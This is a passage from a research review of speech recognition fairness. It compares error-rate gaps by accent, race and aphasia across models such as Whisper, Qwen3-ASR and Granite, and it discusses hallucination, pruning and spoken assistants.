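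The relative gap has another weakness, which *Race and Mortality Revisited* discusses for health statistics. As failures become rarer, the relative gap in failures tends to grow and the relative gap in successes tends to shrink. If we ignore inserted words, the tiny model got 96.4% of first-language speakers' words right and 88.1% of second-language speakers' words, a relative advantage of 9%. The large model got 99.1% and 95.8% right, a relative advantage of 3%. Moving from the tiny model to the large one therefore widens the relative gap in errors but narrows the relative gap in correct words, and the article argues that choosing one of these measures over the other is arbitrary.

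A ratio can make a worse model look fairer. In the archive, NVIDIA's Canary-1B and its faster variant, Canary-1B-Flash, both had a WER of 4.0% for second-language speakers. For first-language speakers, Canary-1B had a WER of 0.8% and Canary-1B-Flash had 2.3%. The ratio of second-language to first-language WER is therefore 5.0 for Canary-1B and 1.7 for Canary-1B-Flash, but the Flash version's ratio is lower only because it made more errors with first-language speakers, which gives second-language speakers no reason to prefer it.

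The absolute gap is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on which group the others are compared with. Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained a Dutch system with and without altered copies of its training recordings. They tested both versions on five groups of people talking to a machine, and the version trained with the altered copies made fewer errors for all five. Errors fell most for native teenagers, the best-served group, so the average gap between them and the other groups grew from 13.2 to 18.7 points. But when the researchers compared all five groups with native adults on the telephone, the average gap shrank from 25.5 to 21.5 points.

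Moonesinghe and Beckles recommend using the absolute gap to judge whether a disparity is getting smaller, and the relative gap to judge whether it is on its way to being eliminated. For Whisper, the number of extra corrections second-language speakers have to make fell by more than half, but the figures give no evidence that increasing model size alone would ever make the groups equal.

### Pooled figures and tonal languages

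Roll and Graham report a relative gap of 244% for Whisper tiny and 504% for Whisper medium, compared with 231% and 360% in the archive alone. Their headline figures pool several collections, and a simple average of the error rates in their table gives nearly the same results, 245% and 495%. Two of the three second-language collections are learners' exam and practice recordings, while the first-language speakers were all reading aloud, so part of the 504% comes from the kind of speech rather than accent.

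The pooled gap also peaks at the medium model, not the large one. On the exam recordings, Whisper medium had a WER of 20.7%, compared with 16.5% for small and 13.9% for large. Problems with long or hesitant recordings seem a more likely cause than accent. Roll and Graham also say that Microsoft's Phi-4, the newest model they tested, has the largest gap, but in the archive its ratio of 4.5 is lower than those of Whisper large and Canary-1B. The archive supports their claim about proportions within the Whisper family, but the pooled figures are a poor guide to how large the gap is.

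Roll and Graham's second hypothesis was that models would do worst on speakers of tonal languages. Canary-1B and the other Canary models all had higher error rates for these speakers, but Roll and Graham do not report whether the difference grew or shrank with model size, so the result does little to show whether larger models narrow the gap. They interpret the higher error rates as a sign that models perform poorly when a speaker's first language is structurally far from English. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* found no clear link of that kind. Its models did best on Asian accents, and their error rates for speakers of Romanian and Italian, which are closely related languages, differed by nearly 20 points.

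### Other families and other accents

A newer test, *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem of mixed collections. It uses recordings of 156 people with 14 accents of English acting out customer service calls. Everyone used the same calling platform, and annotators followed the same rules for every accent. None of the material had been public, so the models could not have trained on it. The table shows error rates on five accents for smaller and larger versions of Qwen3-ASR and IBM's Granite, and for two successive releases of NVIDIA's Parakeet that are the same size.

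| Accent | Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | Granite 2B | Granite 8B | Parakeet v2 | Parakeet v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General American | 5.6% | 5.0% | 7.9% | 7.5% | 6.2% | 5.5% |
| Scottish | 12.3% | 11.1% | 16.5% | 15.8% | 12.4% | 12.1% |
| Indian | 11.0% | 10.3% | 18.8% | 15.7% | 9.9% | 9.7% |
| Chinese | 11.7% | 10.3% | 18.8% | 14.8% | 12.6% | 12.9% |
| Singaporean | 12.4% | 10.9% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 12.4% |

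The larger Qwen3-ASR model made roughly a tenth fewer errors than the smaller one on most accents. The absolute gaps narrowed and the ratios hardly changed, so there is no sign of the worsening that Roll and Graham found in Whisper. The larger Granite model made 21% fewer errors on Chinese-accented speech and 16% fewer on Indian-accented speech, but only 5% fewer on General American and 2% fewer on Singaporean. The Chinese and Indian gaps therefore narrowed in both absolute and relative terms, while the Singaporean gap stayed as wide as before.

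A new version of Parakeet, no larger than the previous one, reduced errors by 11% for General American speakers, left them unchanged for Singaporeans and slightly increased them for speakers with Chinese accents. This resembles what Roll and Graham call conformation bias, although model size was not the cause. Each accent had only 10 to 16 speakers, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be chance.

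Beck and colleagues conclude that a better average does not guarantee a smaller relative gap between accents. Parakeet v3, for example, is more accurate overall than Canary-1B but has a larger relative gap between its best and worst accents. They report the gaps as 48% for Parakeet and 26% for Canary, but the error rates in their table give 148% and 126%, so Parakeet's gap is larger either way. Their results also depend heavily on how they split the audio. Whisper large-v3 had an average WER of 10.7% on segments cut by hand and 42.9% on fixed 30-second chunks, so splitting the audio carelessly could hide any effect of accent.

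The ratio can also fall as a model grows. In *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), Whisper small had a WER of 55.00% and Whisper large 38.15%. OpenAI's figures for the same models on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, are 3.43% and 3.00%. The ratio of Nepali-accented to LibriSpeech WER drops from 16 to 13 because the small model already made so few errors on audiobooks that there was little room to improve. However, the two tests differ in their recordings as well as their accents.

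Comparing models from different families reveals less about size, because they also differ in training data and design. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) found that, on African-accented English, large models built on text models were only slightly better than Whisper models half their size in a few subject areas, and worse on conversation. Within one family, *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) gives average error rates over 16 accents of 16.62% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 16.07% for the 1.7-billion-parameter one, a modest gain from nearly tripling the size.

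### Sixteen systems from 2021 to 2025

The second question is whether newer systems have a smaller accent gap than older ones. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems, from Mozilla's DeepSpeech in October 2021 to Meta's Omnilingual ASR in November 2025, on eight datasets that the systems' developers had not used in their own evaluations. For each dataset, it compared a standard accent, usually Mainstream US English, with the accent that had the highest average error rate.

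The average gap over the period ranged from 9 points, for Irish English compared with southern British English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented English compared with Mainstream US English in readings from *The Little Prince*. To see whether the gaps were closing, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between release date and gap. A correlation of −1 would mean that every new system had a smaller gap than the one before. The correlation was statistically significant for only two datasets, the recordings from Britain and Ireland (−0.75) and L2-Arctic, a collection of sentences read by second-language speakers (−0.60).

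Neither of those gaps closed. On L2-Arctic, the best system for Vietnamese speakers still had a 10-point gap. On the recordings from Britain and Ireland, the gap widened again with the most recent releases, and the last system's gap was about average for the whole period.

Metzger and colleagues think the gaps persist because new systems sometimes lose accuracy on minority accents. To measure this, they look at every pair of systems in which the later one has the higher error rate and calculate the increase:

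d(j → i) = WER of system i − WER of system j, where i came out after j and d > 0

The mean degradation is the average of these increases. Suppose four systems, in order of release, have error rates of 10%, 6%, 9% and 8% for some accent. The third and fourth are worse than the second, by 3 and 2 percentage points, so the mean degradation is 2.5 percentage points, even though the last system is better than the first.

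| Dataset | Minority accent | Mean degradation, minority accent | Mean degradation, standard accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-Arctic, reading | Vietnamese | 11.4 points | 3.9 points |
| L2-Arctic, spontaneous | Korean | 9.8 points | 7.5 points |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 points | 11.6 points |
| Britain and Ireland | Irish | 16.5 points | 8.4 points |
| ALLSSTAR, *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 points | 2.5 points |
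| ALLSSTAR, human rights declaration | Cantonese | 3.8 points | 1.2 points |
| ALLSSTAR, short sentences, list 1 | Nkore (Uganda) | 11.8 points | 2.3 points |
| ALLSSTAR, short sentences, list 2 | Nkore (Uganda) | 14.1 points | 2.7 points |

The minority accent has the higher figure in every dataset, and the difference is significant in all but the Speech Accent Archive and the recordings from Britain and Ireland. But the same proportional increase adds more percentage points to an error rate that is already high. If a new system doubles everyone's errors, an error rate of 2% rises by two points and one of 10% rises by ten. The table therefore partly reflects the existing gaps. Dividing each increase by the earlier system's error rate would show whether errors also rise proportionally more for minority accents.

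### Weak points in the comparison

The spontaneous part of L2-Arctic has only 22 samples. It includes no American speakers, so one of the researchers recorded the only American sample. The Irish speakers are all men, while half of the southern English recordings come from women, so the gap between the two groups may reflect sex as well as accent.

The Speech Accent Archive result seems inconsistent with Roll and Graham's. Metzger and colleagues attribute the high figure for Americans to very poor results from the first large version of Whisper, but Roll and Graham measured an error rate of 0.9% for a large Whisper model on native speakers reading the same paragraph. Metzger and colleagues cut the readings into pieces of 50 speech sounds each, and pieces that begin or end mid-sentence may have caused the errors. If so, the high figure has little to do with accent.

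Choosing the minority accent with the highest average error rate also makes a decline harder to find. If one accent's error rate fell from 30% to 10% over the period while another's stayed at 22%, the second would have the higher average, so the analysis would use that one and leave out the improvement in the first. Tracking every accent, or choosing the accents beforehand, would avoid this.

With 16 systems, a rank correlation must be below about −0.5 to be significant, so the test could miss a moderate decline. The eight datasets come from four collections, with four from ALLSSTAR and two from L2-Arctic. The two datasets that show a significant decline come from different collections.

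The most serious difficulty is that release date does not measure scale. The largest setbacks came with Meta's MMS, a 2023 model that, according to Zhang and colleagues, Meta fine-tuned on speech in 1,162 languages. Its error rate for Nkore speakers was 45 points higher than that of the earlier Whisper large-v2 on one list of short sentences and 65 points higher on the other. Its transcripts include misspellings such as "please costella escr to bring these things". Zhang and colleagues connect its weak English with the aim of covering many languages. Omnilingual ASR, which produced some of the other large setbacks, covers even more. These results show that accuracy fell much more for accented speakers than for American speakers when developers put breadth ahead of English, but they do not show what happens when a developer makes an English system larger.

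Canary-Qwen is a better example for Metzger and colleagues' argument because it ranked near the top of the Open ASR Leaderboard. On one of the lists, its error rate for Nkore speakers was 6.7 points higher than the first large Whisper model's, which was released almost three years earlier. Whisper correctly transcribed one sentence as "the salt shaker is empty", but Canary-Qwen transcribed it as "the sword sheikah is empty".

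Zhang and colleagues' study of Dutch provides a closer comparison because they tested the same commercial product, Microsoft's service, in June 2024 and again in July 2025. They conclude that company updates do not always improve accuracy for diverse speakers or reduce the gaps between them. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) cites Metzger and colleagues as evidence that scale has not closed the gap so far, but leaves open whether more data and larger models will.

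### The benchmarks developers choose

Metzger and colleagues also offer an explanation for the setbacks. They listed every English test that developers reported when introducing these systems. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations used a benchmark designed to include a range of accents, and four of the ten model families (WavLM, MMS, SeamlessM4T and Omnilingual ASR) had no such evaluations. The count excludes OpenAI's test of Whisper on CORAAL, presumably because everyone in that collection speaks varieties of African American English. Including it would only raise the total to 13.

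Developers use benchmarks both to show that a model is good and to check that a change has not broken anything. Meta wanted MMS to cover more languages, so it tested English mainly to make sure that accuracy had not fallen too far. Those tests would have revealed a loss of accuracy on American English but not on Nkore-accented English. Meta did test MMS on Common Voice, which includes some minority accents of English, but it averaged the results across many languages, so those accents had almost no effect on the score.

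This explanation is plausible and fits other results. In *GigaSpeechBench*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 systems on YouTube recordings of six English accents. ElevenLabs Scribe v2 has a lower average error rate than Whisper large-v3 on the short English clips of the Open ASR Leaderboard, but it had a higher error rate on all six accents (36.4% against 27.2% for Scottish English, for example, and 25.6% against 17.6% for Japanese-accented English). Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus made between 9% and 25% fewer errors than Whisper on all six, though some of the researchers work at Alibaba. The test includes no mainstream American speech, so it cannot show whether the gap narrowed.

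It is harder to show that the choice of benchmark causes the setbacks. MMS and Omnilingual ASR had no accent tests, but each also covers more than a thousand languages, and either fact could explain their results. NVIDIA used nine benchmarks for Canary-Qwen, three of them accent-aware, and the model still regressed on Nkore-accented speech. If the explanation is right, setbacks on an accent should become rarer once developers start testing for it. The Open ASR Leaderboard may eventually provide some evidence, because Srivastav and colleagues include CORAAL in its test of long recordings.

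### What a clean test of scale would hold fixed

A clean test of whether size narrows the accent gap would vary only the number of parameters. Every model would have the same design and training settings and learn from the same recordings and transcripts. Researchers would segment the test audio, decode it and score the output in the same way for each model. The Whisper models come close to this, but OpenAI changed the training of its later large models, and Roll and Graham do not say which large model they tested. Developers usually increase size and training data together, so a separate experiment would keep size fixed and vary the data.

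Chen and colleagues have already built suitable models in OWLS, where average WER on English fell from 12.1% with the smallest model to 6.3% with the 9-billion-parameter model. Other researchers could run these models on Beck and colleagues' call-centre recordings, which are free to download. If errors on Singaporean and Scottish speech fell by a larger proportion than errors on General American, scale alone would be closing the gap. A smaller proportional fall would support Roll and Graham's law in a second model family. Because the OWLS training data is public, researchers could also try to estimate how much speech in each accent the models were trained on.

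## Whether the design of the model changes who is misheard

Speech recognition designs differ in how they learn which words tend to follow which. CTC systems have no language model, Whisper's decoder learned from its training transcripts, and systems such as Qwen3-ASR and Canary-Qwen use a text model trained mostly on standard written English. Such a text model could widen the gaps between groups by turning dialect into more standard sentences, or narrow them by filling in words that the encoder represents badly.

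### Nine models on the same recordings

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (April 2026) compared nine models of these three designs: a CTC version of wav2vec 2.0 fine-tuned on 960 hours of audiobooks, three versions of Whisper, and five models that pass sound to a text model. The researchers tested all nine on the Fair-Speech voice commands and about 16,400 Common Voice recordings, using the same normaliser throughout.

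The table gives their error rates for Black and white speakers on Fair-Speech, the ratio calculated from those rates, and the max/min ratio that the researchers report across all seven ethnic groups.

| Model | Source of language knowledge | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers | Black-to-white ratio | Max/min ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | None | 41.6% | 26.3% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
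| Whisper small | Own decoder | 18.6% | 10.5% | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Whisper medium | Own decoder | 12.4% | 9.8% | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Whisper large-v3 | Own decoder | 10.2% | 9.4% | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | Text model | 11.0% | 3.0% | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | Text model | 8.5% | 2.8% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | Text model | 11.7% | 4.9% | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Granite Speech 2B | Text model | 13.4% | 10.0% | 1.3 | 2.5 |
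| Granite Speech 8B | Text model | 12.1% | 7.6% | 1.6 | 2.3 |

All nine models had their highest error rates for Black speakers. For Whisper large-v3, the difference between Black and white speakers was within the margin of error, since the 95% confidence intervals for Black speakers (9.6% to 10.8%) and white speakers (8.2% to 10.6%) overlapped. The intervals for these two groups did not overlap for the other eight models. The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling recordings, not people, and each person made about 45 recordings, so the real uncertainty is larger for every model.

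### Whether text models widen the racial gap

The researchers conclude that text-model decoders do not amplify racial bias. Their main evidence is that Granite 8B has a max/min ratio of 2.3, compared with 3.1 to 4.0 for the Whisper models. But this ratio compares Black speakers with whichever group had the fewest errors, which was Asian speakers for all three Whisper models and Pacific Islanders for Granite 8B.

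Comparing Black speakers with white speakers instead, as the 2020 audit of commercial systems did, gives quite a different result. The ratio is 2.4 to 3.7 for the two Qwen3 models and Canary-Qwen, and 1.1 to 1.8 for the versions of Whisper. The two Granite models fall within Whisper's range, and none of the five text-model systems has a narrower racial gap than Whisper large-v3.

Despite its high ratio, the 1.7B version of Qwen3-ASR had the lowest error rate for Black speakers of all nine models, at 8.5%. The ratio is high because the model made very few errors for white speakers. Whisper large-v3 comes close to equality largely because it made more than three times as many errors for them.

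That high error rate for white speakers is also in doubt. Meta's results for large-v2 give a ratio of 2.4, the same as Canary-Qwen's. If Meta's results are more accurate, most of the apparent advantage of Whisper's design disappears. The results by age suggest something unusual about these recordings. People aged 46 to 65 had the highest error rate of any age group with Whisper large-v3 (11.4%) and the lowest with Qwen3-ASR 1.7B (2.8%). It is hard to see why older voices would be the hardest for one model and the easiest for another. One guess is that some recordings cause Whisper trouble for a technical reason, and that older and white speakers happened to make more of them.

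Even with agreed figures, the nine models could not show what the decoder contributes because, as the researchers acknowledge, they also differ in their encoders and training data. The closest to a controlled comparison is between the two Granite models, which have the same type of encoder and differ mainly in the size of the text model. The larger one made 10% fewer errors for Black speakers and 24% fewer for white speakers, so the Black-to-white error ratio rose from 1.3 to 1.6. The max/min ratio fell, partly because the larger model made more errors for Asian speakers, previously the best-served group. The researchers count this fall as an improvement in fairness, which seems generous. This is only one pair of models, but it gives some reason to worry that a bigger text model helps white speakers more than Black speakers.

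### Accents and condensed audio

The text-model systems have a clearer advantage on accents. Their error rates on the Common Voice recordings with Indian accents ranged from 7.2% to 12.9%, compared with 13.2% to 19.0% for Whisper and 25.2% for wav2vec 2.0. However, they were also trained on more text. Common Voice takes many of its sentences from Wikipedia, a standard source of training data for text models, so some of these models may have been trained on the sentences the volunteers read.

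The researchers found large differences among the text-model systems, which they attribute to how much each system condenses the encoder's output before the text model receives it. Qwen3-ASR condenses it little, and Canary-Qwen condenses it a moderate amount. Granite uses a Q-former, a module that summarises a stretch of sound in a few vectors and might discard fine details of pronunciation. Across accents, the max/min ratio was 1.8 for Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, 2.0 for Canary-Qwen and 3.3 for Granite 2B.

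This is weak evidence that condensing harms some accents more than others. The group with the lowest error rate was always the Australians or the Canadians, with fewer than 100 recordings each, so a few errors can change the max/min ratio a lot. The pattern does not appear in the much larger Indian and American groups, which have 511 and 1,193 recordings. The ratio of Indian to American error rates was 1.35 for Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, 1.23 for Canary-Qwen and 1.24 for Granite 2B. On Fair-Speech the pattern was reversed, with a lower max/min ratio across ethnic groups for Granite 2B than for Qwen3-ASR 1.7B.

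Two earlier studies compared Whisper with MMS, Meta's multilingual system, which builds on wav2vec 2.0 and has no decoder like Whisper's. In *Unveiling Biases while Embracing Sustainability*, Kulkarni, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) found that Whisper did better across accents on short sentences read in English, but MMS did better on a second collection, Casual Conversations. They call this collection spontaneous speech, but also write that everyone in it said the same words, which suggests that the speakers were reading too.

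*The Balancing Act* (Kulkarni, Qureshi and colleagues, 2024) used the Portuguese part of the same collection, in which speakers read from Dostoevsky's *The Idiot* for about two minutes. It found a significant difference between men and women with three versions of Whisper but not with MMS. Recordings this long do not fit into Whisper's 30-second window, so differences in how the software divided them could have affected both studies. Neither study gives strong evidence that one design is fairer.

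### Invented words on Indian-accented speech

The most striking result in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* concerns hallucination. Invented words count as insertions, but so do ordinary mistakes such as an extra "the". The table separates insertions from other errors for Indian-accented speakers.

| Model | WER | Inserted words | Substituted and deleted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 17.6% | 3.22% | 14.4% |
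| Whisper medium | 13.2% | 1.53% | 11.7% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 19.0% | 9.62% | 9.4% |

Large-v3 got more of the speakers' words right than the smaller models did, but it added so many extra words that its total error rate was the highest of the three. Many of these additions were loops, in which the decoder repeats a phrase and each repetition makes the next more probable. When one person read a sentence about an officer called Boyd, the model wrote "the 1st day of the 1st day of the 1st day of". On the same recordings, the text-model systems had insertion rates of at most 3.1%. Large-v3's insertion rate for American accents was 0.96%.

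The researchers call this an accent-specific fault and advise against using large-v3 on accented speech without protection against hallucination. The advice is sensible, but the evidence that Indian accents cause the fault is weak. The model added 495 words over 511 recordings, and the software allowed up to 440 tokens in each transcript, so two or three runaway transcripts could account for most of the added words. The confidence interval for the 19.0% runs from 9.5% to 43.5%, as we would expect if a few recordings dominate the result. It also includes Whisper medium's 13.2%.

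Large-v3 can fail badly on Indian-accented speech, but it is not clear that it does so more often than the smaller models. It was probably the best of the three for most of these speakers. Its 19.0% error rate fairly reflects the total number of errors, but it is a poor guide to what a typical Indian speaker would experience.

### Added silence, noise and missing sound

The same researchers then tested each design on damaged recordings. They added background noise or echo, inserted silence at a random point, or replaced parts of the speech with silence, which they call masking. With less sound to go on, a decoder relies more on what it has learned about language.

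With silence equal to 25% of a recording's length, Whisper small's error rate for African accents roughly quadrupled, while its rate for Canadian accents barely changed. The max/min ratio rose from 3.2 to 15.0, but it was back to roughly 3.2 when the silence was 50% or 75%. The researchers suggest that a little silence triggers loops for particular accents. Chance is a simpler explanation, since a few loops among only 51 recordings with African accents would be enough to cause the increase.

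Whisper large-v3 behaved just as erratically. Adding 75% silence lowered its error rate for Indian accents from 19.2% to 14.5% but raised the rate for speakers from England from 7.7% to 30.4%. Almost all the increase for England came from inserted words. These opposite changes would be odd if something about Indian pronunciation made the model loop. It seems more likely that loops are rare, unpredictable events that can affect any group, and that a small change to a recording can start or stop one.

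Noise had a smaller effect, but one that may be more relevant to everyday use. With moderate background noise, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B's error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents and from 5.8% to 7.4% for American accents, but fell slightly for Canadian accents. The gap between accents can therefore be larger on a busy street than in a quiet test.

Masking shows most clearly how the designs differ. The researchers silenced 30% of each Fair-Speech recording and counted the words that each model inserted.

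| Model | Inserted words | Share from repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 51,797 | 86% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10,365 | 35% |
| Granite 8B | 10,187 | 49–57% |
| Granite 2B | 7,689 | 49–57% |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 4,552 | 30% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 1,353 | 3% |

Repetition made up less than 2% of the insertions from wav2vec 2.0, so loops seem to come from decoders that write one token at a time. A text model alone does not prevent them, since Granite and Qwen3-ASR both use one and Granite looped about as much as Whisper. The ranking fits the idea that heavily condensed sound makes loops more likely. It is better evidence for that than the accent results were, although these systems also differ in other ways.

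Under this heavy masking, the ratio of the highest to the lowest error rate across ethnic groups fell for every model, but no group benefits when error rates are so high. Whisper small's error rate, for example, rose from 11.5% to 57.8%.

### How often Whisper invents text, and for whom

For *Careless Whisper* (2024), the best-known study of hallucination, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues used interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that usually follows a stroke or other brain injury, and with a control group without it. In April and May 2023, they ran 13,140 segments through OpenAI's service twice. Invented text usually changed from one run to the next, so they looked for segments whose two transcripts differed and checked those by hand.

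Whisper invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Of those transcripts, 38% included something harmful, such as violence, false details about a person or a made-up web address. One speaker described someone calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". The method could only detect inventions that differed between two runs, so the true rate was probably somewhat higher.

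Invented text appeared in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the control group. Pauses seem to be part of the reason, since on average 41% of each segment from a person with aphasia contained no speech, compared with 15% for the control group. In a regression that controlled for pauses, word count and the speakers' backgrounds, longer pauses were linked to more invented text, while aphasia itself no longer had a statistically significant effect. The regression implies that going from 15% to 41% without speech raises the odds of invented text by about 28%.

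Neither race nor sex had a significant effect on how often Whisper invented text. For race, this is very weak evidence that the rates are equal, because only 27 of the 437 speakers were African American. The published figures imply a 95% interval for African American speakers' odds that runs from about a third of white speakers' odds to more than twice them.

When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 segments in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 still produced invented text. Some of this improvement would have happened without an update, because the same audio doesn't cause a hallucination every time. The researchers also found no invented text in the output of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI or Rev AI for these segments, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had picked the segments because Whisper failed on them, and the other systems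 might have failed on different ones.

*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, compared six commercial services on speech from people with aphasia, using transcripts from October 2023. It found that all six had error rates 6 to 10 points higher for these speakers than for the control group. Whisper was the third most accurate service for people with the mildest type of aphasia and the least accurate for those with the most severe. Only 12 people had the most severe type, but the result fits the idea that Whisper's design works well for fluent speech but poorly for speech with long gaps.

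### Newer figures on hallucination

Later work shows that the problem remains in Whisper and also occurs elsewhere. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested OpenAI's models on 1,810 clips without speech, which should produce empty transcripts. Large-v3 wrote words for 62% of the clips of room tone, 97% of the music and 90% of other sounds. Large-v2 was worse, at 86%, 99% and 99%. The tests left out the retries that Whisper's own software makes when a transcript looks faulty, so many users would see lower rates, though some popular software for running Whisper also omits the retries.

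A larger model does not necessarily invent text less often. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that Whisper small produced text for 73% of their non-speech recordings and large-v3 for 87%. They cut these rates to 14% and 27% by adjusting the encoder's internal activity while the model ran, with a small loss of accuracy on speech.

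Systems built on pretrained text models also produce text when there is no speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech rather than OpenAI's Whisper, reports that Qwen3-ASR wrote text for 25% of files containing only noise, and a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-Audio for 36%. The Qwen3 model may have had extra training for whispered speech, so its figure may not apply to the standard version. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that using a pretrained text model prevents this error.

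Training a model not to write words when nobody is speaking can make it miss real speech. Zolkepli found that a Malay version of Whisper, trained partly on non-speech audio, wrote words for only 17% of the room-tone clips. But it also recognised just 41% of a set of phrases spoken by a synthetic voice, compared with 70% for large-v3. Training on both non-speech audio and spoken examples of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent worked better. The best model trained this way wrote words for 2.4% of the room-tone clips and recognised 83% of the phrases.

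Tests on music and empty rooms cannot give error rates by race or dialect, because nobody is speaking. They matter for fairness if some people pause longer or record in noisier places. Koenecke and colleagues expect more hallucination for very old people and second-language speakers for this reason, but did not test it. The usual fairness datasets would probably miss much of the effect, because their clips are short and contain little besides speech. Zolkepli found hallucinations in 55% of clips from a general YouTube collection, but in only 0.4% of clips from a collection of podcasts and YouTube already trimmed to the speech.

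The nearest thing to a rate by race is the rate of inserted words on Fair-Speech, which for Whisper large-v3 was 1.25% for Black speakers, 0.64% for white speakers and 1.71% for Native Americans. Some of these insertions are ordinary mistakes. With Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, insertions account for only 0.4 points of the 5.7-point gap between Black and white speakers, and the rest comes from words the system got wrong or left out.

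### Smaller versions of a model

Developers often compress a finished model to make it cheaper to run, either by pruning it (removing parts of it) or by distilling it (training a smaller model to imitate it). *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* tested pruning on a system that joins the encoder of Whisper large-v2 to a text model, Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers removed the encoder's top layers two at a time, and each time retrained the projector that connects the encoder to the text model. Since the text model stayed the same, this is a more controlled test of design than comparing finished products.

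| Layers removed (of 32) | WER, all speakers | WER, Black | WER, white | WER, Asian | Black-to-white ratio | Black-to-Asian ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 27.2% | 20.6% | 13.7% | 1.32 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 28.1% | 20.1% | 13.1% | 1.40 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 25.2% | 34.3% | 22.7% | 16.3% | 1.51 | 2.10 |
| 6 | 32.0% | 42.8% | 28.4% | 22.2% | 1.51 | 1.93 |
| 8 | 37.6% | 51.0% | 31.7% | 26.5% | 1.61 | 1.92 |

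After the first cut, the average error rate improved slightly, but the rate for Black speakers rose by 0.9 points. A developer who looked only at the average would have concluded that the cut did no harm. The rise is small, and the researchers tested seven groups, so it could be chance. The evidence from later cuts is stronger. After eight layers were removed, the gap between Black and white speakers had grown from 6.6 to 19.3 points.

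The researchers compare Black speakers with Asian speakers, and that ratio ends slightly lower than it began. The ratio between Black and white speakers rises from 1.32 to 1.61. The upper layers of the encoder therefore seem to matter more for Black speakers than for white speakers, though the study does not show why. It used a single training run for each setting, and the full system was already much less accurate than Whisper on its own.

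LoRA, a method that trains a small number of extra weights in the text model, lowered the average error rate of the unpruned system from 21.6% to 17.7%, but the ratio of Black to Asian speakers' error rates rose from 1.99 to 2.20. The extra training data came from Common Voice, so the adaptation was not aimed at Black speakers.

For accents, by contrast, the ratio between groups' error rates hardly changed. In the English part of Common Voice, removing eight layers raised the error rate from 11.1% to 17.8% for American speakers and from 15.8% to 24.8% for speakers from India and South Asia, so the ratio went from 1.42 to 1.39. The projector was also retrained on Common Voice data, which may have kept error rates for these speakers from rising further.

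Evidence on other kinds of compression is scarce. According to *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, a 2024 study by Yi-Cheng Lin and colleagues found that distilling self-supervised speech models increased gender bias and reduced age bias, while one form of pruning reduced bias. The study measured associations inside the models, not errors in transcripts, so it is only loosely related to who gets misheard.

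Compression also affects hallucination, sometimes reducing it. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cites evidence that Distil-Whisper, a distilled version, hallucinates less on long recordings than the original. Large-v3-turbo, which has a much smaller decoder than large-v3, wrote words for fewer of Zolkepli's non-speech clips than large-v3 did, but it was far more prone to loops when a recording contained a repeated phrase. None of these results is broken down by group.

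### Spoken assistants

Some assistants now answer speech with speech, so there may be no transcript to score. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) tested two of them, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live, by asking questions about short texts. Google's speech synthesiser read the 120 texts in 24 voices covering two genders, three age bands and four accents.

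| Accent of the synthetic voice | Correct answers, gpt-realtime-2 | Correct answers, gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin | 88.1% | 89.8% |

OpenAI's assistant gave a wrong answer about one time in eight to the Mandarin-accented voices and about one time in sixteen to the American voices. Both assistants were also less accurate for some age groups than for others, by 3.2 and 2.5 points.

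All the voices came from one synthesiser, so the gaps could partly reflect how well it imitates each accent. Shamsaie and Modarressi reasonably argue that the gap in OpenAI's assistant rules out one explanation, that Google's model does better with Google's voices. But the synthesiser could still make Mandarin-accented English less clear, or more stereotyped, than real speakers do. They compared the synthetic voices with real recordings and found similar patterns, but only for encoders that anyone can download, not for the two assistants. Each accent had only six voices, and none represented African American English.

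The test cannot separate mishearing from poor reasoning, since a wrong answer could come from either. A user who gets a wrong answer from a spoken assistant may also be unable to tell whether it misheard the question, whereas someone who dictates a message can read it before sending it.

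## Whether women or men are misheard more often

Speech recognition models make more errors on women's speech in some tests and on men's in others, and the result can reverse when the same model transcribes a different set of recordings. Many researchers had expected more errors for women, because men supply most of the speech in several well-known training collections.

### The expectation that men are favoured

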